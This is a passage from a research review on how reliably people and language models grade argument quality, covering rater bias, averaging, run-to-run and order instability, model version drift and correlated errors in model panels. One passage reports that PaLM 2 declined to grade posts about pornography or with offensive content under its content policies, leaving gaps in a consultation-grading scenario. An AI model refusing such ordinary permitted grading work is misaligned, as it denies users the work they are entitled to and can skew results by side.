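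Unclear criteria explain more of the disagreement. In one of the Dagstuhl posts, someone argues for banning plastic water bottles except in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina, and complains that "big companies get 1000% of the profit". The three experts gave the post 3, 1 and 2 for effectiveness. The expert who gave the 1 scored it no higher than either colleague did on any of the fifteen dimensions, which looks more like severity than a particular objection to the post. The guidelines define effectiveness but cannot specify how effective an argument must be to earn a 2.

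The dimensions also overlap. For 16 of the 736 pairs, crowd workers said they preferred one post because the other used irrelevant reasons. The experts' scores for local relevance should match these preferences most closely, but they matched less well (0.45) than the scores for global relevance (0.71). Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but Lauscher and colleagues' linguists had similar trouble telling the dimensions apart.

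Better criteria might therefore help, and people can agree about the quality of argumentative writing in some settings. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) reports an alpha of 0.95 between two raters for both the content and the overall quality of school essays, and 0.77 for relevance. Still, an essay written for a set task gives raters more information to judge by than a short forum post does, and two raters are a small sample.

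Alpha was higher in the Dagstuhl team's main rating than in its trial, but it is hard to tell how much the improved guidelines helped, because the team had also cut the number of raters from seven to three and the number of possible marks from four to three. The students' simplified definitions did not produce more agreement than the experts' originals once all the students' ratings were counted.

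### Raters who already have a view

People tend to favour arguments for what they already believe, which psychologists call myside bias. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, asked 112 Americans how true they thought eight political claims were, from 1 to 7. They then rated one argument for each claim, from 1 to 6, on how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Half the arguments were good, and half contradicted themselves partway through. The good ones scored 0.68 points higher on average. Each extra point of belief in the claim added about 0.20, so a firm believer rated an argument about 1.2 points higher than a firm disbeliever.

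In three earlier experiments, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, also found that people's prior beliefs could affect their ratings of an argument more than its quality did. The size of that difference depends on how bad the bad arguments are, and using gibberish for them would presumably reverse it. Another of their results is harder to explain away. For each topic, they built a left-wing and a right-wing argument from essentially the same self-contradicting sentences, changing the order and giving them opposite conclusions. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that left-leaning participants preferred the left-wing version and right-leaning participants the right-wing one.

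These participants were judging quality in general. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, isolated relevance by asking students only whether a reason supported a claim. One bad argument held that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. They then separated two things that a simple count of errors would mix up: how well a student tells good arguments from bad ones, and how readily the student accepts arguments of either kind. If H is the share of good arguments a student accepts, F is the share of bad ones, and z converts a share into a distance on the bell curve, then

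> discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> strictness: C = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A student who accepts 80% of the good arguments and 40% of the bad ones has a d′ of 1.09 and a C of −0.29. One who accepts 60% and 20% has the same d′ but a C of 0.29, which means the second student tells good arguments from bad equally well but is stricter. Wolfe and Kurby found that students could tell relevant reasons from irrelevant ones equally well whether or not they agreed with the claim, but rejected more arguments of both kinds when they disagreed.

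Raters with this kind of myside bias grade the other side's arguments more severely, so the bias can cancel out only if the panel is balanced. Suppose every rater adds half a point to arguments for their own side and takes half a point off the others. If four-fifths of the panel are on the left, left-wing arguments average 0.3 points too high and right-wing ones 0.3 too low. Choosing open-minded raters would probably not help much, since *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reviews studies in which open-mindedness hardly predicts the size of the bias. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement in the Dagstuhl corpus comes from this bias, because the corpus does not record what its raters believed.

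### When several marks are valid

Letting belief affect a mark can be rational. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a model by Hahn and Oaksford (2007) in which prior beliefs ought to influence how strong an argument seems. A resident who has seen street closures succeed in five other towns has good reason to find a report of a sixth success believable, while one who has seen five failures has good reason to ask for the figures. They can give the report different marks for acceptability without either making a mistake.

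A mark that changes with the name on the argument is much harder to defend. In *The partisan penalty*, a set of four studies with 4,406 participants, people judged the same political reason weaker when it carried the opposing party's label, and their judgments reversed when the researchers swapped the labels. A party label adds nothing to the support a clear reason gives its conclusion, though it might occasionally help a reader work out what a vague reason means.

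Perspectivists hold that several ratings of the same item can be valid and that researchers should preserve them instead of reducing them to one. Romberg and colleagues apply this view to argument quality, and take the experts' modest agreement as a clear sign that such judgments are significantly subjective. But differences in how severely raters mark, and skewed marks, also lower alpha, so a modest alpha alone can't establish that the judgments are subjective. The case for perspectivism is stronger where researchers can explain why the raters differ.

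Raters may disagree about an argument's effectiveness because effectiveness is defined by the effect on an audience, and an argument that persuades one audience may not persuade another. If all three liberals who rated a news editorial for El Baff and colleagues (2018) found it effective and all three conservatives did not, each group accurately reported the editorial's effect on its own side, and the average of the six ratings would not describe either audience.

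Ratings of relevance and sufficiency can also vary because raters fill in unstated premises differently. The dispute over the corn flakes had a similar cause. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) treats such variation as information about how people can read a text.

Some differences, however, are errors. A rater who praises an argument for dealing with deliveries has misread it if it never mentions them. A perspectivist who accepted every rating would have to accept that one too, along with marks that depend on a party label. One remedy is a further round in which people explain the labels, so that researchers can separate misreadings from real differences of interpretation. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes this for another language task. It takes more work than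 collecting marks, and someone has to judge the explanations as well.

### The average as a standard

If raters differed only through independent random error, averaging would solve most of the problem. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to estimate the reliability of tests, gives the correlation to expect between the average marks of two similar panels. With k raters in each panel and an agreement of r between individual raters, it is

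> kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For overall quality, taking alpha as a rough value for r, the average of three experts' ratings (alpha 0.44) would have a reliability of 0.70, and the average of ten crowd workers' ratings (alpha 0.14) would have a reliability of 0.62. That fits Wachsmuth and colleagues' impression that five crowd ratings per post are too few and ten may be enough. Even a grader that knew the true quality of every post would correlate with the three experts' average at only about 0.84, the square root of 0.70. A model with a much higher correlation would have to be reproducing the three experts' errors.

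Differences between groups do not average out in this way. A larger panel gives a more stable average, but that average still depends on the mix of groups in the panel. Suppose ten residents read this argument: "Closing the high street will not stop anyone reaching the shops, because the car park is only 400 metres away." Eight of them give it a 3 for sufficiency. The other two, who cannot walk far, give it a 1. The average is 2.6 and the majority mark is 3. A model grader that gives the argument a 3 agrees perfectly with the majority, and the two low marks count as noise. If the researchers drop those two raters for inconsistency, agreement rises to 100%, but the panel loses the two people who knew from experience that 400 metres can be too far to walk.

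Averaged ratings are therefore a fair standard for separating clearly good arguments from clearly poor ones, if the panel is balanced and the raters know enough about the subject, but they are a poor guide to small differences in quality. Testing only on posts where the experts were unanimous gives a firmer standard, but it leaves just 122 of the 304 posts for cogency and 99 for local relevance, and these are probably the easy ones.

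On a contested public question, it makes more sense to compare a grader with each group of raters separately than with the average of all raters. A grader that agrees with the average at 0.6 might agree about equally with everyone, or closely with one side and hardly at all with the other. Some researchers build models that predict individual raters' marks, but Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that these models generally do better for raters who tend to agree with the other raters.

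## How a language model produces a grade, and how stable the grade is

Asking which raters a grader agrees with makes sense only if the grader gives an argument much the same mark each time. Marks can differ between two runs with identical instructions. They can also change with the order in which two arguments appear, small edits to the instructions, and the choice or version of the model. Most of the evidence comes from tests on chatbot answers, summaries and school essays, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong in grading arguments than to how often it does.

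### From prompt to mark

A grading program sends the model a prompt, a text that combines the argument, the issue, the stance and the rubric. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next word. Suppose the prompt asks how sufficient the premises of the high-street argument are, and the probabilities are 55% for "1", 40% for "2" and 5% for "3". A setting called the temperature controls how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable mark, which is 1. At temperature 1 it picks a mark at random according to these probabilities, so about two runs in five produce a 2.

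For this reason, researchers often run a prompt several times and combine the marks. Over many runs of this example, the majority and the median are both 1, while the mean is 1.5. Only the mean shows that the argument was a borderline case.

The program also has to find the mark in the model's output, which can fail. In a trial reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), about 24% of the outputs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict because they hit the length limit before reaching one. Forcing the output into a fixed format almost eliminated the problem.

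The form in which a model is asked to give its judgment also affects the mark. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested several forms with two fairly small models that graded medical and scientific answers. Marks from 0 to 10 were more repeatable than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but not consistently more accurate. Verdicts without an explanation were the most repeatable. Many designers ask for the explanation first so that the reasoning can inform the verdict, but in five of the eight settings accuracy was highest when the explanation came afterwards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak model's faulty critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. However, an explanation written after the mark cannot have influenced it, so the justification an author reads may not be the reason the model gave that mark.

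Accuracy usually fell when the model had to apply all the criteria at once, and the smaller model became more lenient, especially on criteria early or midway in the list. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the majority of three larger models, which may share some of the graders' mistakes. Asking about each criterion separately also seems to reduce halo, where one overall impression influences scores that should be separate. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that it roughly halved halo in essay marks.

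Designers can also add worked examples to the prompt or tell the model to reason step by step. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* compared both methods with plain instructions on 12 open-weight models. Llama-70B with worked examples came closest to the human judgments. Examples also made verdicts more stable, though mostly in the larger models. Step-by-step reasoning can fail outright. *ArgBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32b failed to finish its reasoning on 76% of 7,720 argument-quality items.

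Further training on examples of human preferences, known as fine-tuning, usually makes a model's grades more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six fine-tuned graders with the models they were built from. On hard comparisons, five gave contradictory judgments 21% to 35% less often, and one did so 10% more often. Feng and colleagues attribute the increase to biases in that grader's training data.

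Human raters gave similar results whether they scored arguments singly or compared them in pairs. Models are less consistent. Feng and colleagues had 13 models score chatbot answers one at a time and also compare them directly. Even for the best model, GPT-5-Chat, the scores and comparisons agreed on only 78% of pairs that differed clearly in quality and 42% of pairs that were close. Ties probably explain part of the disagreement, since two answers can easily get the same score.

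### Repeated runs

A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt even at temperature 0, where its verdict should be the same every time. Ayyagari sent identical prompts to four models ten times each and measured the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs with different verdicts. For example, if seven runs favour one answer and three favour the other, 21 of the 45 pairs differ, a flip rate of 47%. On one set of comparisons, the average flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects the cause is tiny rounding differences that depend on how the provider's computers group requests, but did not test this.

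The instability comes from the close cases. Where Gemini's verdict changed between runs, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. This hardly affected Ayyagari's ranking of ten chatbots, because each chatbot's result averaged hundreds of comparisons, and the top places stayed the same in all ten reruns with Gemini. Such averaging doesn't help a resident who submits only one argument about the high street.

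Averaging a few runs of the same prompt reduces this kind of noise. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each, and every model needed only one or two runs to reach a reliability of 0.80. But repetition doesn't correct a constant error, as Sunkavalli points out. If a grader marks an essay 100 points too low on average, with a random spread of 40 points, averaging nine runs reduces the spread to about 13 points but still leaves the grade 100 points too low on average.

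A grader can give the same grade every time and still be wrong. A program that gave every argument a 2, for example, would never contradict itself. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as graders of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its verdicts also depended more on the order of the answers than any other model's. On questions with objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.29, the third lowest of the 21. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable, at 0.98, and had a kappa of 0.84 on the same questions.

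### The order of two arguments

To test for order effects, researchers ask a model which of two texts is better, then swap the texts and ask again. If the verdict depends only on the texts, the model should pick the same one both times. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this with 419 pairs of chatbot answers from LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer often looks attractive. Feng and colleagues used answers of clearly different quality and then answers of similar quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) covers summaries, and *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers chatbot answers that contain advertising.

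| Grader | Texts compared | Verdicts that changed with the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | LLMBar answers | 32% | Yang and colleagues |
| Four MiniMax models | LLMBar answers | 11.7% to 14.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers of different quality | 7% | Feng and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Answers of similar quality | 25% | Feng and colleagues |
| GPT-5-Chat | Answers of similar quality | 44% | Feng and colleagues |
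| GPT-OSS-120b | Summaries, no ties allowed | 24% | *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Summaries, no ties allowed | 53% | *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Answers with advertising | 27% to 28% | *LLMAdBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers with advertising | 30% to 32% | *LLMAdBench* |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues and *LLMAdBench* also count a change from a tie to a preference. Some of the changes are ordinary run-to-run noise. Still, stronger models are clearly steadier on LLMBar, though their verdicts sometimes change too. M2.7, the newest of the four MiniMax models, was at the top of their range. How close a pair is in quality matters at least as much as which model grades it, and people are most likely to want a grader's help with close pairs.

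The order of the messages can have a large effect when an older, smaller model judges persuasive writing. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the more persuasive of two messages. It was right 82% of the time when the successful message came second and 31% when it came first.

A grader can have no overall preference for either position and still be unstable, because changes in favour of the first text and changes in favour of the second can cancel out. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. Norman and colleagues found that the first answer won 50% of its comparisons, to within half a percentage point, but in *LLMAdBench* the model changed about three verdicts in ten. The texts were different, so the two results may only reflect different tasks. A check on one kind of text is weak evidence about another. Claude Haiku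 4.5 also showed only a small lean in Norman and colleagues' tests, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever text came second in both orders 794 times and whichever came first in both orders once.

The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders and declare a winner only if the verdicts match. This removes any lean towards one position but turns many close pairs into ties. It does not necessarily bring the scores much closer to human ones. *LCES* (2025), which builds essay scores from comparisons, found that 51% of Mistral-7B's verdicts on one set of essays changed with the order. Correcting for this raised the model's agreement with human scores only from 0.51 to 0.54.

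People are inconsistent too. Feng and colleagues gave the same kinds of pairs to 20 graduate students, with different students judging each order. Their verdicts conflicted on 15% of the easy pairs and 33% of the hard ones. These figures mostly measure disagreement between people and are weak evidence of how often one person would change their mind.

### Small changes to the prompt

The order of a prompt's contents can affect the grade even when the model grades one text at a time. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on sorting texts into ordered categories, a task much like marking them low, medium or high. Reordering the categories changed an estimated 10% to 20% of the answers. Moving the worked examples to another part of the prompt changed 10% to 19%, and shuffling them changed 7% to 15%. Random variation between runs accounted for only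 2% to 8%. If argument marks behave the same way, a council that lists "high, medium, low" instead of "low, medium, high" could change roughly one mark in seven.

Rewording the rubric has less predictable effects. Sunkavalli paraphrased the essay rubrics and checked whether the models kept the same order from most to least severe. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.89 for the Portuguese rubric but only 0.56 for the English ones, so about 22% of the pairs of models swapped places when the English rubrics were paraphrased.

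*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) covers graders of AI agents' use of software tools. Replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points, but the effect did not appear with another combination of grader and graded model. A rubric-setter therefore can't know in advance that a small edit is harmless, and has to test the exact prompt they intend to use.

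### Other models and newer versions

The largest differences in Sunkavalli's study were between models. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B marked the Brazilian essays an average of 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them 189 points below. In a collection of American essays, the gap between the most lenient and most severe models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Correlation with human scores, a usual measure of accuracy, does not reflect these differences, because it stays the same if a grader takes 200 points off every essay. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models.

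A new version of the same model can be a different grader:

| Change of model | Average change in marks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Suppose the council grades submissions as they arrive, and its supplier moves from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through. If grades for arguments shift as those for essays did, submissions graded after the switch would score lower by about 13% of the scale. If campaign groups submit early and individual residents submit late, the change would unintentionally favour the campaigns. Keeping the old model is not always possible, since the provider withdrew Sonnet 4 in the middle of Sunkavalli's study.

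The council could keep a fixed set of arguments and have each new version of the model mark them again. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts reliably, though the smallest needed about 100. Adjusting a model's marks to match human ones also helps but leaves much error. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

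Severity matters less when a grader only ranks texts, but models also differ in how they rank. In one of Ayyagari's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet models put 18% to 29% of chatbot pairs in opposite orders. Some of the chatbots' answers were cut off, which may have contributed to this.

### Panels and shared errors

Taking a majority vote of several unreliable graders works well when their errors are independent. Suppose each of three graders is right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two are right in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

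Yang and colleagues tested juries made up of repeated runs of a single model. To allow for shared errors, they gave each item its own probability q that a run will judge it correctly. If p is the average accuracy of a single run and ρ is the correlation between errors, then across items

> q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is close to 0, every item has nearly the same q, and voting helps. When ρ is close to 1, q is near 1 for some items and near 0 for the rest, so further runs repeat the same right and wrong answers. For a jury of three, accuracy is the average of 3q² − 2q³ over all items.

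If p is again 0.7 but ρ is also 0.7, about what Yang and colleagues measured for the MiniMax models, all three votes are right in 60.3% of cases and exactly two in 10.1%, so the majority is right in 70.4%. The two extra votes add less than half a percentage point to the accuracy of a single vote, compared with 8.4 points if the errors were independent.

The real juries behaved much like this. For the Qwen3 models, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97. Qwen3-1.7B got 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs right with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The formula's typical error on this test was under one percentage point, compared with about eight when assuming independence. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the same votes, so the small error shows that the formula describes the juries well but doesn't show that it could have forecast their results.

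Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to judging sufficiency. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

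> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best member was more accurate than the panel.

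Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, but even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten models comparing chatbot answers were worth 3.5 independent votes. Changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove the shared errors. In Kohli's test, step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the worth of the nine models, to 1.9 independent votes.

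Panels can still make verdicts steadier. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three strong models changed its verdict when the order of the texts changed on 6.7% of easy pairs, compared with 7.2% for its best member. Debate between copies of Qwen3-4B, however, raised this rate from 13% to 33%. Yang and colleagues saw accuracy rise by up to 32 percentage points when a weak model debated a strong one. But their program replaced unreadable first-round answers with votes for the first text and didn't record how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from debate.

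People's errors are also correlated, but apparently less so. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same items. If that holds for arguments, a council that already uses five models would probably learn more from adding a few residents than from adding a sixth model.

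## How model grades compare with expert grades

Few collections of arguments have been graded by people trained in argumentation, so few allow a direct test of models against experts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues ran such a test on the Dagstuhl posts in 2024, using models from 2023 that have since been replaced. The study still matters because later work, including *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, cites it as evidence that models can assess some aspects of quality. Newer tests use newer models, but most compare them with crowd workers or with a single overall mark.

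### The Dagstuhl posts and the models of 2023

The two graders were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's PaLM 2. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues left out the stronger GPT-4 because it cost too much. They also tried Meta's Llama 2, but the smallest version gave no scores and the next largest version's scores looked random. For each dimension they wrote four prompts, which used either the experts' definitions or the students' simplified ones, with or without a request for an explanation. They ran every prompt at least three times on each of the 304 posts and counted each run as a separate rater.

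PaLM 2 gave no mark in about 23% of cases, compared with 1% for GPT-3.5. Most of the missing marks were due to its content policies, which stopped it from grading posts that were about pornography or contained offensive statements. A council that used such a grader on a heated consultation would get no marks for some of the angriest submissions, which probably don't come equally from both sides.

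When PaLM 2 gave marks, they hardly varied between runs. Alpha was 0.98 or 0.99, falling to between 0.76 and 0.78 when the model had to explain its marks, compared with 0.40 among the experts. This repeatability is no evidence that the marks are right, though the paper treats it as a sign of the models' potential reliability.

PaLM 2 generally agreed with people more than GPT-3.5 did. Its highest alpha was 0.71, for both appropriateness and global relevance. The other narrow dimensions on which the models did well were credibility and emotional appeal. All of these except global relevance concern how an argument comes across to an audience. The paper does not list cogency, local relevance or local sufficiency among the models' best dimensions.

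On both kinds of sufficiency, alpha between GPT-3.5 and the experts was below zero, meaning that they disagreed systematically. Leniency alone can produce a negative alpha, as it may have done with the crowd workers' marks, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had the idea of sufficiency backwards. Suppose the experts give 90 posts a 1 and ten posts a 2, and the model gives the first group a 2 and the second a 3. The model has put the posts in exactly the experts' order, but because every mark is one point too high, alpha is −0.46 when the marks are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

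Something like this may well have happened, because GPT-3.5 strongly favoured 2s when it had the experts' definitions, while the experts mostly gave 1s for global sufficiency. Such leniency would still make it a poor judge of the high-street argument, since a grader that rarely gives a 1 for sufficiency would not mark the argument down for its main fault.

### Agreement on the easy posts

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with the experts only on posts that all three experts had given the same mark, so that disagreements among the experts would not affect the comparison. For cogency, local relevance and local sufficiency, this left between a third and two-fifths of the posts.

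The resulting figures are not comparable to the experts' alpha of 0.40, which covers all the posts. On the posts where the experts were unanimous, their own alpha is 1 by construction. The model's 0.71 doesn't show that the model is a better rater than the experts, because it was measured only on these easier posts.

Each dimension also has its own set of posts, so a difference between two dimensions may come from the posts rather than from how well the model applies the criteria. The experts were unanimous on only 53 posts for appropriateness and 66 for global relevance, the two smallest sets, so a few posts can change alpha substantially for these dimensions.

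### How extra runs raise alpha

The paper also recommends models as additional raters. When Mirzakhmedova and colleagues added five PaLM 2 runs to the three experts' marks, alpha rose from 0.40 to 0.50, and they concluded that a powerful model can significantly increase the agreement of human annotations. But the experts' marks had not changed, so the experts agreed with each other only as much as before.

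Eight raters form 28 pairs. Three of these pairs are expert with expert, 15 are expert with model, and ten are model with model. Alpha is roughly the average agreement over all pairs. If *a* is the agreement between an expert and a model run, and *b* is the agreement between two model runs, then

> alpha ≈ (3 × 0.40 + 15*a* + 10*b*) / 28

For alpha to reach 0.50, the sum in the brackets has to be 14. The experts' pairs contribute 1.2. If the runs are nearly identical, with *b* at 0.98, their pairs contribute 9.8. That leaves 3.0 for the 15 mixed pairs, so *a* needs to be only 0.20. A model that agrees with the experts half as well as they agree with each other would therefore lift alpha from 0.40 to 0.50.

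Even a model that agreed with the experts no better than chance (*a* = 0) would lower alpha only a little. With five near-identical runs from such a model, alpha would be 0.39, and a sixth run would raise it to 0.44.

The published figures fit this account closely. The table gives alpha for the three experts plus a growing number of runs. The GPT-3.5 column uses the simplified definitions.

| Runs added | Expert–expert pairs | Expert–model pairs | Model–model pairs | Alpha with PaLM 2 | Alpha with GPT-3.5 |
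|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

When *a* is 0.34 and *b* is 0.77, the formula gives every figure in the PaLM 2 column to two decimal places. When *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.76, it does the same for GPT-3.5, and 0.76 is also the alpha the paper reports between GPT-3.5's runs. The formula is generally only an approximation, because alpha estimates chance agreement from all the graders' pooled marks.

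Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that adding GPT-3.5 lowers agreement, but the GPT-3.5 column shows this only for the first few runs. By the fifth, alpha has passed the experts' own 0.40, although the model agrees with the experts no better than it did at the start. Adding enough runs of a consistent model will produce a high alpha, whatever grades it gives the arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that several runs of one model can substitute for several people.

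Adding a single run is a fairer test, because it forms no pairs with other runs. PaLM 2 then lowers alpha from 0.40 to 0.37, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.34 with each expert. This is a respectable result, though probably slightly worse than another expert would have achieved. The same calculation gives an agreement of about 0.16 between an expert and a student, based on the alpha of 0.25 for both groups together. So PaLM 2 agreed with the experts roughly twice as well as the undergraduates did, at least on the posts it graded. This estimate covers both disputed and unanimous posts, and it is better evidence for the model than either result the paper emphasizes.

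### Later tests on short arguments

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, from May 2026, tested 12 open-weight (downloadable) models ranging in size from 7 to 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Each model compared all 13,952 argument pairs in Webis-ArgQuality-20 on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, choosing A, B or a tie. The study used the majority answer from three runs.

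The best grader, Llama-70B with three worked examples from the same topic, made the same choice as the crowd worker on 53% of pairs. Picking at random matched on 36%. Always answering "A", without reading the arguments, matched on 47%, so the model's gain over that baseline was a modest six percentage points.

The paper describes the result as moderate agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. That figure should be read with caution, because the same table gives a kappa of 0.286 for random picking and about 0.43 for always answering "A", and both would be close to 0 on the usual definition. Calculating kappa from the 53% agreement instead gives a value between 0.2 and 0.3, depending on how often the model calls a tie.

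The low figure may partly reflect noise in the human choices rather than poor grading by the models. Each pair had only one crowd worker's choice to match, so even a perfect grader might not have scored much higher. The models' agreement with each other also suggests that the human choices were noisy. When the Bradley-Terry model converted choices into scores, Llama-70B's scores correlated at 0.47 with the crowd's and at 0.83 with those of Qwen2.5-72B, a model from a different company that was given no worked examples. The two models clearly grade by similar standards. Those standards could be sound but obscured in the crowd's scores by careless choices, or they could reflect a shared bias, such as favoring fluent prose. The correlations alone don't show which explanation is right.

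*ArgBench*, an April 2026 benchmark of 46 tasks from earlier datasets, tests models against the Dagstuhl experts' marks. It scores the models by macro F1. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Random guessing among three equally common labels would score about 0.33. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 0.504 when rating the posts low, medium or high.

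Further training on such tasks helped a little. Two smaller models reached the best score, 0.562. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 did so after training on some of the experts' marks, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so after training on the benchmark's 45 other tasks. The DeepSeek model scored only 0.513 when it trained on the experts' marks instead. There may be too few posts to learn from, or the marks may depend on habits of the three experts that models can't infer from the text.

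GPT-4.1 with worked examples had the best average score across the nine quality tasks in *ArgBench*, at 0.477. The same model averaged 0.664 on tasks such as identifying an argument's stance and 0.560 on tasks such as spotting fallacies, though these averages aren't strictly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of labels. Model size also helped less with quality than with the other skills. Moving from the smaller to the larger version of a model changed the quality average by between −0.025 and +0.062. If the quality tasks were too complex for the models, we would expect size to make more difference. Disputed marks are a more likely explanation for the low scores, because a larger model can't predict noise any better than a small one.

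The weakest result comes from *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated debaters whose positions change according to the strength of the arguments they receive. A language model extracted the claims from each message, identified which side each one supported and scored its strength from 0 to 1. As a check, the researchers ran the model on 100 arguments from IBM's ranking set. It extracted a claim from 97 of them and identified the side correctly for 94, but its strength scores correlated with the crowd's ratings at only 0.089. A small program trained on IBM ratings reached 0.720.

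The comparison favoured the trained program, which had learned from the same family of data, including any habits of that crowd. The language model produced its strength scores as a by-product of extraction. It also scored restated claims, which had probably lost some of the original wording, and that wording mattered because IBM's raters had judged whether to recommend the argument "as is". Still, telling which side a premise supports is evidently much easier for a model than telling how strongly it supports it. A designer who needs both should not assume that a model that gets the side right will also get the strength right.

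### Speeches: the right order, the wrong scores

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used better human data. It drew on 631 opening speeches on 76 debate topics, averaging about 600 words, which IBM had collected to test its debating system, Project Debater. Human expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The rest came wholly or partly from machines, including GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Fifteen experienced raters scored each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The raters were not argumentation experts, but the average of 15 ratings is far steadier than one worker's choice.

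Sternlicht and colleagues compared 23 models with these raters in two ways. First, they took pairs of raters who had marked at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one member of each pair with a model, and measured agreement again. Several models agreed with the remaining rater about as well as the original partner had, and Qwen-72B agreed better. Second, they compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score. Larger models generally did better here, and those with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly. More advanced models didn't always do well, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was among those that underperformed.

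Measures of agreement and ranking can put models in opposite orders. Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter version on agreement but lower on ranking. A model can do well on agreement by giving high and low scores about as often as people do, even if it often gives them to the wrong speeches.

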